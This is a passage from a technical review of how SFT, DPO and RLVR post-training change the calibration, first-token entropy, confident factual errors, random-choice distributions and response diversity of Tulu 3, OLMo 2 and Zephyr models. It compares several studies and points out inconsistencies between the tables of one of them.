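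For SFT the assumption is much harder to defend. The training set is far smaller, and Ai2 assembled it to teach a model to follow instructions, not as a sample of medical exams. A model can lower its loss on such data by adopting the assured tone of the responses, and the loss doesn't penalise it if its confidence also rises on questions the data don't cover. This would explain the 14.9%, but it is a guess, and a theory that applies only when the test resembles the training data is hard to disprove, because any contrary result can be blamed on a mismatch between the two.

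Overtraining is another possible explanation. The same paper points out that image classifiers are often overconfident even though they are trained with cross-entropy, because training tends to continue after the loss on held-out data has begun to rise. Language model developers watch that loss closely during pretraining and stop before it rises. Fine-tuning that passes over a small dataset more than once can go past that point, and the argument about easy gains then fails because only gains on new data count.

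The evaluation methods also differed. The Zephyr models were given five solved examples and then answered freely, while Luo and colleagues gave a one-line instruction with no examples and measured the probability of an answer letter. Some of the difference between the two SFT checkpoints may come from these methods rather than from training.

The best evidence for the theory's account comes from an experiment that wasn't designed to test it. Xiao and colleagues trained the finished Tulu 3 model a little further, using plain cross-entropy on the correct letters of 3,000 questions from their pool. This was another round of SFT, but on data like the test questions. ECE fell from 19.5% to 2.4% on the pooled questions, where accuracy rose by less than two points, and from 12.1% to 6.9% on ARC-Challenge. Tulu 3's original SFT had used the same loss on different data and left the model overconfident.

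Even then, cross-entropy training did not reliably fix calibration. In one variant, the researchers trained the model to predict the text of the questions as well as the answers. Accuracy on the pooled questions rose to 90%, a surprisingly large gain from 3,000 examples, but the ECE was 8.8%, more than three times that of the simpler version. Overtraining could explain the higher ECE, though the experiment doesn't settle this.

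A more direct test, which nobody seems to have run, would measure the SFT checkpoint on questions that Ai2 left out of Tulu 3's SFT data but that come from the same sources. Ai2 has published the data and named its sources, so such questions could be collected. If the theory is right and Ai2 stopped training in time, calibration error should be small on these questions and grow as questions become less like the training data. If the checkpoint is just as overconfident on these questions as on others, the problem comes from the SFT stage itself, and DPO only made it worse.

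## First-token entropy and confident factual errors in Tulu 3

Luo and colleagues' exam figures for Tulu 3 begin at the SFT checkpoint, so they don't show how much SFT itself changed. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested the base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked open questions, so the model had to produce a name or a date instead of choosing a letter. Each of the three stages made the model more certain about the first token of its answer and raised the number of wrong answers it gave with high confidence. However, other tables in the paper contradict some of these figures, so the choice of comparisons matters.

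### The four checkpoints

The test has 22,267 questions. Of these, 12,509 come from PopQA, which turns database entries about people, places and works, many of them obscure, into questions. The other 9,758 come from TriviaQA, a collection written by trivia enthusiasts. Each checkpoint answered by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step, and a program compared the answer with a list of accepted names. Huang and colleagues define the model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the *T* tokens in its answer:

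$$\bar p=\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Bigr)^{1/T}$$

A confident error is a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.95 or more. In one example, Qwen3-8B places the Battle of Waterloo in France, rather than in what is now Belgium, with a confidence of 0.989. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors from models other than Tulu 3 and agreed with the grading program on 98.6% of them, so grading mistakes probably don't inflate the counts much.

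The second measurement is first-token entropy, the entropy of the model's distribution over the first token of its answer. Huang and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Raising *e* to the entropy gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy.

| Tulu 3 8B checkpoint | First-token entropy (nats) | Equally likely tokens | Confident and correct, share of all questions | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
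| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 3.625 | 38 | 6.5% | 63 | 4.2% |
| SFT | 2.818 | 17 | 13.3% | 258 | 8.0% |
| DPO | 2.150 | 9 | 21.3% | 621 | 11.6% |
| RLVR | 1.936 | 7 | 24.6% | 852 | 13.5% |

SFT accounts for nearly half of the fall in entropy, DPO for about two-fifths and RLVR for the rest. The top token's lead over the second also grew, with the largest increase during DPO. The top token was typically 3.5 times as likely as the second in the base model and 7.6 times as likely in the final release.

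RLVR had almost no effect on Tulu 3's calibration error on medical exam questions. In this test, it added 231 confident errors, a 37% increase that is too large to be chance. The two results are compatible because the number of highly confident errors can rise substantially while the average gap between confidence and accuracy barely changes.

### More confident answers, and more of them wrong

The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures and does not appear in the paper. The base model gave about 1,508 confident answers, of which 63 (4.2%) were wrong. The final release gave about 6,334, of which 852 (13.5%) were wrong.

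The number of confident errors grew by a factor of 13.5 because the model was confident 4.2 times as often and the share of confident answers that were wrong grew by a factor of 3.2. If that share had stayed at 4.2%, the increase in confident answers alone would have raised the number of confident errors to about 265. The share matters to someone who acts on every answer with confidence above 0.95, since it is the chance that such an answer is wrong, while the count matters to someone who has to correct the model's errors on a fixed set of questions.

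The answers that each stage added to the confident group were also wrong more often than those already in it. SFT added a net 1,700 confident answers, of which 11% were wrong. DPO added 2,154, with 17% wrong, and RLVR added 972, with 24% wrong. Sharpening would produce this pattern, because it lifts less and less certain answers over a fixed threshold. But Huang and colleagues don't report the overall accuracy of each Tulu 3 checkpoint, so we can't tell how much of the change came from sharpening and how much from the model changing its answers.

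An error rate of 13.5% on answers scoring above 0.95 doesn't by itself show overconfidence. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of these answers if the score were the probability of the whole answer, but it is a geometric mean of token probabilities. *MARS (2024)* points out that scores normalised by length in this way don't form a probability distribution. A three-token answer with a geometric mean of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.95³, or about 0.86, so a calibrated model could be wrong on 14% of such answers. The comparison with the base model is safer, because its answers were about as short and it made far fewer errors at the same score.

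Sampling again rarely exposes these errors. In a test on Tulu 3's DPO checkpoint, Huang and colleagues drew five answers to each question and discarded the result if fewer than three agreed. This removed 4.6% of the confident errors. A low figure was predictable, because an answer with 86% of the probability will nearly always be the majority among five samples. Asking the model to review its own answer removed 99.5% of the confident errors, but it also removed all but 1.9% of the confident correct answers, because the model had started to say that it didn't know.

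### Why measure the first token?

The geometric mean depends on the answer's length and phrasing. Suppose a model replies "The capital of France is Paris" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99. If it gives "The" a probability of 0.75, "capital" 0.9 and each of the next three words 1, the geometric mean is 0.935. The answer misses the threshold because the model might have started the sentence differently.

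A longer answer can also raise the score. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts (2025)* gives the example of a request to explain Obama, paired with the absurd answer "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". Llama 3 8B gives "Harry Potter" a probability near zero, but once those words are in place, it gives the rest of the title a probability near one, so a longer title raises the average.

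First-token entropy avoids both problems because the model computes that distribution before it has written anything. The measure would miss uncertainty that came later, but in short factual answers most of it seems to come at the start. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested the measure on 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA with three post-trained models. They scored each answer by the entropy of its first meaningful token, skipping punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". A correct answer had lower entropy than a wrong one 82% of the time. Sampling ten more answers and measuring how many agreed in meaning with the first did slightly worse, at 79%. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, after allowing for wrong answers being longer, they found almost no relation between entropy and answer length on PopQA and a weak one on TriviaQA.

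Length can badly distort the other measure, as the Zephyr checkpoints show. The last column below comes from *The Alignment Tax (2026)*, which averaged entropy over all tokens in answers to 200 questions.

| Zephyr checkpoint | Answer length in tokens (correct, wrong) | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | First-token entropy | Average entropy per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
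| Base (Mistral 7B) | 3.0, 3.2 | 186 | 6% | 3.148 | 1.175 |
| SFT | 9.6, 12.5 | 13 | 14% | 1.981 | 1.055 |
| DPO | 29.3, 40.9 | 655 | 16% | 0.698 | 0.776 |

SFT nearly eliminated Mistral 7B's confident errors at the 0.95 threshold because the model had started to answer in sentences, which rarely reached 0.95 whether they were right or wrong. The SFT model gave only about 93 confident answers in total. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, it had 1,473 confident errors and the base model had 1,341. The DPO model's answers were longer still, yet it had 655 confident errors at 0.95, so DPO must also have made the model assign much higher probability to its wording.

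Low first-token entropy may mean only that the model is sure it will open with a full sentence, as when an answer begins with "The capital of" and its first token is "The". This probably explains part of Zephyr's fall from 3.148 to 0.698. The average entropy over all tokens fell by only 10% after SFT and 34% after both stages. These figures probably understate the fall, because the average includes only the ten most probable tokens at each step, which understates the entropy of a wide distribution.

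Tulu 3 is a cleaner case, since its answers are about three tokens long and more likely to open with the name. Huang and colleagues say that length stayed within 0.2 of 3.2 tokens at every stage, but their table gives 2.5 for the base model's correct answers and 3.5 for the DPO model's wrong ones. Longer answers make it slightly easier for the later checkpoints to reach 0.95. If all the uncertainty is in the first token, that token needs a probability of 0.88 in an answer of 2.5 tokens and 0.85 in one of 3.2. That difference is too small to explain much of the rise in confident errors.

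### Conflicts between the paper's tables

Results for Llama 3.1 8B appear in three places in the paper, apparently on the same questions each time, and the numbers don't match. The combined accuracies in the middle column are weighted averages of the PopQA and TriviaQA figures.

| | Main comparison of base and post-trained models | Breakdown by question set | Stage-by-stage table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
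| Base: confident errors | 38 | 23 | 63 |
| Base: confident correct answers | 1,406 | 6,690 | about 1,445 |
| Base: accuracy | 55.3% | about 39% | not given |
| Meta's Instruct version: accuracy | 45.6% | about 51% | not tested |

Post-training made Llama 3.1 8B ten points less accurate in the main comparison but twelve points more accurate in the breakdown. These results can't both be right for the same answers, and other model families in the paper show the same reversal. The results might come from different prompts or separate runs, but Huang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

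Gabriel and Wang's results provide a partial outside check. They found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 27% of PopQA questions and 64% of TriviaQA questions correctly, which averages to about 43% when weighted by Huang and colleagues' mix of questions. That is close to the 45.6% in the main comparison, but the breakdown's 42.8% for PopQA alone looks far too high next to Gabriel and Wang's 27%. The check doesn't cover the base model, which Gabriel and Wang didn't test, and they graded answers with another language model instead of a list of names.

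There are also smaller errors. The main text reports that Llama 3.1 8B kept only 1.9% of its correct answers after self-review, but the appendix gives that figure for Tulu 3's DPO checkpoint and 93.6% for Llama.

With this many conflicts, any multiple of the base model's count is unreliable. Tulu 3's 852 confident errors are 13.5 times the 63 for the base model in the same table, but 22 times the 38 in the main comparison and 37 times the 23 in the breakdown. Comparisons within the stage-by-stage table are more reliable, because most faults in the grading or the question set would affect all four checkpoints alike. The increase from SFT to DPO to RLVR also doesn't involve the disputed base figures. The step from base to SFT does, and it is weaker evidence also because post-trained models normally received their questions in a chat template, which accounted for part of the rise in other models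 in a control in the same paper. The conflicting tables still show the same direction of change. Meta's Instruct version has many more confident errors than its base model in both tables that include it.

Some of the best evidence about DPO comes from models that Huang and colleagues trained themselves. They started from Mistral 7B Instruct and ran one pass of DPO over 3,000 preference pairs at three values of the penalty weight β. First-token entropy fell from 0.907 to 0.840, 0.798 and 0.743 with β at 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, so a smaller β gave a sharper model, as the formula for DPO's optimum predicts. The number of confident errors changed very little, from 1,615 before training to 1,595, 1,630 and 1,701 at the same β values. After ten passes there were about 2,140 confident errors, and accuracy had fallen from 47.8% to 42.9%.

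### A second entropy ladder for Tulu 3

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured entropy at the same four stages of Tulu 3 8B, using questions with many acceptable answers. Each of 96 prompts asked for one word, usually a member of a category such as trees or cheeses, and each checkpoint answered every prompt 20 times. The entropy of the answers was 3.92 bits for the base model, 2.93 after SFT, 2.88 after DPO and 3.00 after RLVR.

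In both experiments, entropy fell sharply during SFT. Parikh's experiment probably understates the fall, because an entropy estimate from 20 samples can't exceed 4.32 bits and the base model was already close to that limit. Parikh also notes that part of the fall comes from the base model learning to answer at all. After SFT, first-token entropy on factual questions fell by another 1.27 bits, but the entropy of one-word choices hardly changed.

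The type of question may explain this. Preference training could make a model more confident about who wrote a novel without making it more likely to answer "oak". The unit of measurement may matter too. Parikh ignored capital letters and punctuation when comparing answers, but first-token entropy counts a choice between "Paris" and "**Paris**" as uncertainty. If DPO mainly made Tulu 3's formatting more consistent, Huang and colleagues' measure would fall but Parikh's would not. Summing the first-token probabilities of all the ways to begin the same answer would distinguish the two explanations.

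### The branching factor

First-token entropy says nothing about the rest of a long response. For that, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, which is the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at an average step. For a response of *N* tokens to a prompt *x*,

$$B(x)=\exp\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\Bigr)$$

where *H* is the entropy of the whole response in nats. If a model chooses among seven equally likely first tokens and the next two are certain, *B* is the cube root of 7, about 1.9. Inside a twelve-token sentence, the same single choice gives about 1.2, so branching factors are only comparable between responses of similar length or at matching positions.

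Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 samples per prompt, keeping only the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability at each step. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions, news, stories and other tasks. Post-training divided the branching factor by two to five overall, and by up to ten at the start of a response. One example is a drop from about 12 to 1.2, though an appendix describes these figures as averages over the whole response, so the exact position is unclear. Tulu 3's drop at the first token is of the same order, from the equivalent of 38 equally likely tokens to 7.

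The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, in both base and post-trained models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model generated more text. A model apparently becomes more predictable by conditioning on its own text, and post-training lowers the branching factor from which this decline starts.

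They suspect that post-training does this largely by making responses begin in a particular way. In one experiment, the base version of Llama 3 70B wrote the responses, but whenever its next-word prediction was uncertain, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied the word. Most of these insertions came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. This suggests that the base model could already produce narrow continuations and needed only a few words to start one. It would also explain why the first token changes so much more than the average token.

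Most of these studies compare a base model with a finished one, but Yang and colleagues also measured some SFT and DPO checkpoints separately, using a story-writing task with 11 plots. For OLMo 2 7B, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. For the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT. In a third lineage, from the open-source RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO lowered it further to 2.17. They did not test any Tulu 3 checkpoints or any checkpoints trained with RLVR.

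## Random choices under a hundred wordings in OLMo 2 and Tulu 3

Entropy and the branching factor measure how widely a model spreads its probability, but not whether the probabilities change with the context, as a predictor's should. Requests for a random choice are a good way to test this. "Give me a single random digit from 0 to 9" has only ten possible answers, so a couple of thousand samples are enough to measure the whole distribution. A researcher can then change the wording and measure it again.

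A good predictor may favour some digits over others. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) cites psychological surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people, asked for a number from 0 to 9, chose 7. A model that predicts what people write should also favour 7, at least when the text sounds like a person guessing, and should favour it less when the text sounds like the output of a program. Distance from a uniform distribution therefore measures how well a model follows the instruction. To test whether the model still predicts from context, one can measure how much its distribution changes with the wording.

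### A hundred ways to begin the answer

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, measured this movement in OLMo 2 7B and Tulu 3 8B, using the base, SFT, DPO and final RLVR checkpoints of each. Their 15 tasks included rolling a die, choosing a prime number under 50 and choosing an integer between 101 and 200. For each task, they kept the request the same and varied the opening of the answer, which they wrote and the model had to continue. The 100 openings ranged from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally".

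For each opening, they sampled answers until 2,000 were valid, and they skipped any opening where fewer than 1% were valid. With no openings skipped, that makes 12,000 distributions and 24 million valid answers.

The base models' answers depended heavily on the opening. On the digit task, one opening gave a clear peak at 7 and another gave a strong bias towards 1. After SFT, the distributions for different openings were nearly the same. DPO and RLVR then concentrated the probability further, mostly on numbers that were already likely after SFT.

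To put figures on this, Samanta and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions over *n* outcomes by their mean squared difference:

$$d(p,q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-q_i)^2$$

For each task they find the base-model distribution with the smallest average distance from the SFT distributions. They call it the seed, because they compare post-training to crystallization, in which a liquid solidifies around a seed crystal. The distance ratio then compares how far the SFT and base distributions stray from the seed *s*:

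$$r=\frac{\max_{x\in \mathrm{SFT}} d(s,x)}{\max_{x\in \mathrm{base}} d(s,x)}$$

A ratio near 1 means the SFT model's most distant answer distribution is about as far from the seed as the base model's. A ratio near 0 means the SFT model produces almost the same distribution after every opening, and it is close to the seed. Averaged over the 15 tasks, the ratio fell steeply after SFT in both models. The distance from the seed rose slightly in the later stages, as the distributions became sharper than the seed.

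The other measure takes the smallest set of outcomes that holds 90% of the seed's probability and finds the total probability that each other distribution assigns to that set. This probability rose with every stage, reaching about 1.43 times the base model's average for OLMo 2 and 1.28 times for Tulu 3. Since no distribution can put more than 100% on the set, the base averages can't have been above roughly 70% and 78%, respectively.

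The exception was the request for an integer between 1 and 500. The distance ratio fell after SFT as usual, but the mass on the seed's main outcomes fell too. Samanta and colleagues suspect that their measures don't work with so many possible outcomes, and a quick calculation supports this. If a model gave all 500 numbers the same probability, each would appear about four times on average in 2,000 samples, but some would appear once or never. The most common numbers that made up 90% of those samples would hold only about 75% of the model's actual probability, so the set of "main outcomes" would depend partly on chance.

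The 1% minimum for valid answers is also rather low. If a base model gives a valid number 2% of the time, its measured distribution describes those rare cases, not what it usually writes. Ansari required 10% in a similar experiment for this reason. Some of the variety among the base distributions may therefore come from openings that the base model seldom completed with a number.

### Did SFT select a distribution the base model already had?

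Samanta and colleagues argue that SFT selects the distribution on which the openings converge from those the base model could already produce. If an opening made the base model answer like the SFT model, that would be some evidence for Hubinger and colleagues' hypothesis that a post-trained model is still a predictor, but one conditioned on extra context. An assistant that always picks its number in the same way would also explain why the opening stopped mattering.

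Because the seed is the best match among up to 100 candidates, chosen after seeing the SFT distributions, some closeness is guaranteed. The distance ratio partly addresses this problem. If the SFT distributions had stayed as varied as the base ones, no single seed could have been close to them all, so a low ratio is good evidence that SFT made the model less sensitive to wording.

It is much weaker evidence about where the new distribution came from. Suppose every SFT distribution gives 7 a probability of 30% and divides the rest equally among the other nine digits. Suppose also that the closest base distribution is uniform, and that one odd opening makes the base model answer 1 90% of the time. The distance ratio is then 0.0044/0.0711, or about 0.06, even though the seed gives 7 the same probability as every other digit.

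The mass measure makes such an extreme case unlikely. A uniform seed's main outcomes would be nine of the ten digits. These would hold about 90% of the base model's probability if its answers were evenly spread on average, so the relative mass could rise to at most about 1.11. The reported values of 1.43 and 1.28 are higher, which means that typical seeds left out numbers the base models often gave under other openings. But the researchers chose those seeds for their resemblance to the SFT model.

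They also tested whether a seed from one model family works for the other. For each task, they searched OLMo 2's base distributions for the one closest to Tulu 3's average SFT distribution, then followed it through Tulu 3's stages and found the same pattern. They conclude that the seed is a property of the task and the data rather than of one model. This test has the same weakness, because they chose the seed by comparing it with the SFT model it was meant to predict. The result also counts slightly against selection. Ai2 trained Tulu 3 from Llama 3.1, not OLMo 2, so if an OLMo 2 distribution matches just as well, a distribution can match Tulu 3's behaviour without being its source.

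The two families aren't independent either. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* identifies the SFT data for OLMo 2 1B as a version of the Tulu 3 mixture. If Ai2 used similar data for the 7B model, the two SFT checkpoints may behave alike because they learned from many of the same examples.

For open-ended requests, such as a random colour name or a one-word metaphor about time, the 100 openings didn't produce a usable seed. Samanta and colleagues used the average SFT distribution instead and found that DPO and RLVR concentrated probability on its main outcomes. This supports their account of the later stages, but it can't show whether SFT selected anything from the base model. One would also expect this failure if seeds are easy to find on the number tasks mainly because those tasks have few outcomes to match.

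Ansari's results are evidence against selection. Ansari computed the probability of every integer from 1 to 30 by adding up the probabilities of its possible spellings, so there is no sampling error. Distance from uniform was measured as total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. For OLMo 2 7B, it rose from 0.063 in the base model to 0.520 after all post-training. The most likely number became 17, with a probability of 19%. In the base model, 17 had a probability of only 3.8%, barely more than the uniform 3.3%, and 19 was slightly more likely.

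Post-training moved the distribution further from uniform in all 15 pairs of models, but not towards the same number. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. In Qwen3 1.7B, 17 was the base model's most likely number at 18%, and post-training cut it to 0.04% while raising 15 to 99%. Unlike the base models, the post-trained models also avoided multiples of ten. Ansari concludes that one can't predict a post-trained model's most likely number from its base model. But Ansari gave the base models only one wording, and another might have made 17 more likely, which is the reason for trying a hundred.

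Parikh found some evidence for selection that doesn't depend on choosing the best of many prompts. For each category in his one-word test, he took about six popular answers from a panel of 105 models. The base models of Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 already ranked the panel's most popular answer first among these in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, and SFT didn't raise that share. There are exceptions, such as when the models were asked to pick any word. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B never gave "serendipity" in 199 valid answers, while its SFT checkpoint gave it in 27 of 198.

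So base models probably lean towards many of the answers that post-training makes dominant, but it is still unclear whether SFT adopts a whole distribution from the base model. A fairer test would choose one opening using some of the tasks and check whether it also matched the SFT model on the rest. Predicting the seed before SFT would be a stricter test, which Samanta and colleagues list as future work.

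### When the request states the probabilities

It's hard to know how a good predictor should answer a request for a random digit. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this problem by stating the distribution in the prompt, for example 70% A and 30% B. It uses five such targets with two to five outcomes and collects 200 separate answers for each target. For OLMo 2 7B, the average total variation distance from the target rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. It also rose at each stage in a second run with another random seed.

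DPO worsened the match to the requested distribution about as much as SFT did, even though most of the sensitivity to wording had gone by the end of SFT. A distribution that is the same for every wording can still move further from the one the user asked for.

Jang and colleagues gave the base model three worked examples but gave the later checkpoints the request in the chat template, so the prompt might have caused part of the difference. To check, they took the change in weights between the base and SFT checkpoints, added different amounts of it to the base weights, and gave each resulting model the same three-example prompt. The distance was 0.254 with half of the change, 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125%. The 0.317 is almost the same as the 0.321 measured with the chat template, so the change in weights accounts for nearly all of the effect at the SFT stage.

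Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could still approximate the target distributions when it produced many draws together. When Jang and colleagues asked it for 20 draws in one reply, the lists came within 0.10 of all five targets, while its separate answers were 0.34 away on average. Each draw in a list can depend on the earlier ones, but each separate answer is generated without them, and the model keeps making the same choice.

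### Random numbers and games in Tulu 3

At first, researchers blamed RLHF for this kind of narrowing. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which included some early random-number experiments, originally had RLHF in its title. According to a later correction, OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, the model the post discussed. OpenAI had fine-tuned that model on highly rated samples, and a reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in it than in models trained with RLHF.

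West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Tulu 3's stages at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each checkpoint for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were much closer to uniform than those of any post-trained model, and the SFT checkpoint came next. The base models already chose 7 most often, and post-training made its lead much larger.

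Raising the temperature did not undo the change. West and Potts raised it for each post-trained 8B model until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's, but the numbers were still less uniform than the base model's. Much of the extra probability went to tokens that weren't valid answers. A single temperature had corrected most of Tulu 3's overconfidence on medical exam questions, but there the answer was always one of four letters.

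The models also had to write lists of ten numbers and play two games. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent had access to the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the opponent searched the model's most likely hiding place, so the share of rounds the model loses is roughly the average probability it gives that place. A player who chose at random would lose 33% of rounds in rock-paper-scissors and 14% in hide-and-seek.

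| Tulu 3 | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unevenness of numbers in lists (χ²), 8B | 13.9 | 52.3 | 100.8 | 129.1 |
| Unevenness of numbers in lists (χ²), 70B | 29.2 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 18.3 |
| Rock-paper-scissors rounds lost, 8B | 47.9% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| Rock-paper-scissors rounds lost, 70B | 49.4% | 47.7% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| Hide-and-seek rounds lost, 8B | 33.1% | 59.1% | 75.0% | 77.6% |
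| Hide-and-seek rounds lost, 70B | 24.5% | 46.9% | 65.1% | 66.8% |

In hide-and-seek, SFT made the largest difference at both sizes, DPO added nearly as much at 70B, and RLVR added little. In rock-paper-scissors, SFT had a small effect and DPO a larger one. The 70B model lost slightly fewer rounds after SFT, but its win rate also fell, from 34.4% to 26.4%. The stage with the largest narrowing effect evidently depends on the task, even within one lineage.

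Post-training made the numbers in the 70B lists more even, but the post-trained models did this by avoiding repeats, not by choosing more randomly. Their lists most often contained no repeats, which would happen by chance in only about one list in 650. Truly random lists most often contain three repeats, and only the base models matched that.

The post-trained models were still somewhat sensitive to context in the games. In rock-paper-scissors, every post-trained model gave its most likely next move a higher probability after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models did not consistently do this. Post-training had made the next move depend on the previous result in a new way that an opponent could exploit.

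West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest between the 70B base model, Tulu 3's final release and Meta's Instruct version. People compared pairs of four-line poems on four topics for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant, and its poem was preferred overall on only one topic. Overall preference correlated moderately with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Training on such preferences would therefore tend to reward pleasant poems over original ones, but the contest left out the SFT and DPO checkpoints, so we can't tell from it whether preference training caused the differences between the models.

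## Variety of written responses in OLMo 2

Random digits are easy to count, but a request for travel advice has no short list of possible answers, and two samples almost never match word for word. Which training stage seems to narrow longer responses most depends partly on the measure used. Two studies of OLMo 2 7B disagree, with one attributing most of the loss of variety to SFT and the other to DPO.

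### Measuring variety by prediction

Most measures of variety compare texts two at a time, often by the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) uses prediction instead. It gives a separate base model a set of responses, one after another, and records how well the model predicts each one. If the earlier responses make the next one much easier to predict, the set is repetitive. Any pattern that helps prediction counts as repetition, such as a stock opening, a shared plot or a habit of ending with a question.

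The scoring model, usually Qwen2.5-3B, receives the prompt and then the responses, under the headings "Response A", "Response B" and so on. Its surprise at a response is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the text, divided by the text's length in bytes (in English, a byte is roughly a character). For the last of *n* responses to a prompt *p*, this is

$$a_n=-\frac{1}{\lVert r_n\rVert}\log_2\theta(r_n\mid p,r_1,\dots,r_{n-1})$$

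where θ is the scoring model's probability and ‖*r*ₙ‖ the length in bytes. The result depends on which response happens to come last, so the researchers average it over many random orders.

On this measure alone, gibberish would be the most varied writing of all, because reading one string of random characters doesn't help to predict the next. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore multiply the remaining surprise by a weight for plausibility. Let *h* be the average surprise per byte when the scoring model reads each response on its own, after the prompt. The diversity score is

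$$D=2^{-h}\,a_n$$

The weight is close to 1 for very predictable text and close to 0 for noise. The researchers tried the score on artificial sets of ten responses, with these results:

| Set of responses | Surprise at the first response | Surprise after reading nine others | Weight | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random characters | 7.18 | 6.68 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| Paraphrases of one text | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
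| Coherent texts of several kinds | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Several kinds of text with scrambled words | 2.36 | 1.40 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Coherent and incoherent texts together | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

Paraphrases and coherent texts of several kinds start about equally surprising. After nine other responses, surprise falls to 0.16 for the paraphrases but only to 0.31 for the varied texts, which therefore score twice as high. Random characters remain surprising, but the weight reduces their score to almost nothing.

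The last two rows contradict the researchers' prediction that varied, coherent texts would score highest. Both sets containing incoherent text scored higher. The researchers chose the product because it worked in practice, and they acknowledge that other formulas would be just as defensible. The high scores for incoherent text matter when comparing training stages, because sampling from a base model's full distribution sometimes produces incoherent responses, and a few of these could raise its score.

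The remaining surprise did better in a test where the amount of variety was known. The researchers assembled sets of 20 short pieces about rain, with each set using from one to ten formats, such as haiku, recipe and legal disclaimer. The remaining surprise rose steadily with the number of formats, from 9.3 bits per piece to 77.8. It also depends on how many responses the scoring model reads, because even a varied set becomes predictable after enough examples. Scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size.

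Khoriaty and colleagues compared the score with human ideas of variety using McDiv, a benchmark of short texts by crowd workers. A worker wrote five different continuations of a text, then picked one and paraphrased it five times. A good measure should separate the varied sets from the paraphrased ones. With the best possible cut-off, the new score classified 0.846 of the sets correctly on its best task, compared with 0.897 for sentence embeddings. The gap was wider on the other tasks. For story endings, the accuracies were 0.717 for the new score and 0.867 for embeddings. On a harder selection of endings, where counting distinct phrases doesn't help, they were 0.634 and 0.803. Guessing would give about 0.5.

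Even these figures may slightly overstate how well the score works, because the researchers settled on the formula after seeing how it performed on the whole benchmark. Workers also tended to paraphrase their more unusual endings, such as "He scored winner", and the plausibility weight lowers the scores of these sets of paraphrases for a reason unrelated to their lack of variety. Sentence embeddings are therefore better tested, and the new score is useful mainly because it can detect patterns that embeddings miss. The researchers fixed the formula before they scored the OLMo 2 responses, so they didn't tune it to produce the results below.

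### The four checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B

Khoriaty and colleagues took 200 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of typical requests to an assistant, and 100 from NoveltyBench, whose prompts allow many different answers. Each checkpoint answered every prompt ten times at temperature 1, with no restriction on unlikely tokens and a limit of 100 tokens per response.

Long texts are easier to predict per byte because the scoring model has more context. For each prompt, the researchers therefore cut all 40 responses to the length of the shortest, and they dropped prompts whose shortest response was under 50 bytes. This left 150 prompts from AlpacaEval and 39 from NoveltyBench. AlpacaEval prompts were dropped mainly because the base model gave very short responses, and NoveltyBench prompts mainly because the SFT checkpoint answered in a few words.

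| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Score, AlpacaEval | Share of the total fall | Score, NoveltyBench | Share of the total fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.481 | | 0.481 | |
| SFT | 0.329 | 76% | 0.369 | 63% |
| DPO | 0.286 | 22% | 0.312 | 32% |
| RLVR | 0.281 | 2% | 0.303 | 5% |

SFT accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in variety on AlpacaEval and nearly two-thirds on NoveltyBench. DPO accounts for most of the rest, and RLVR changes very little.

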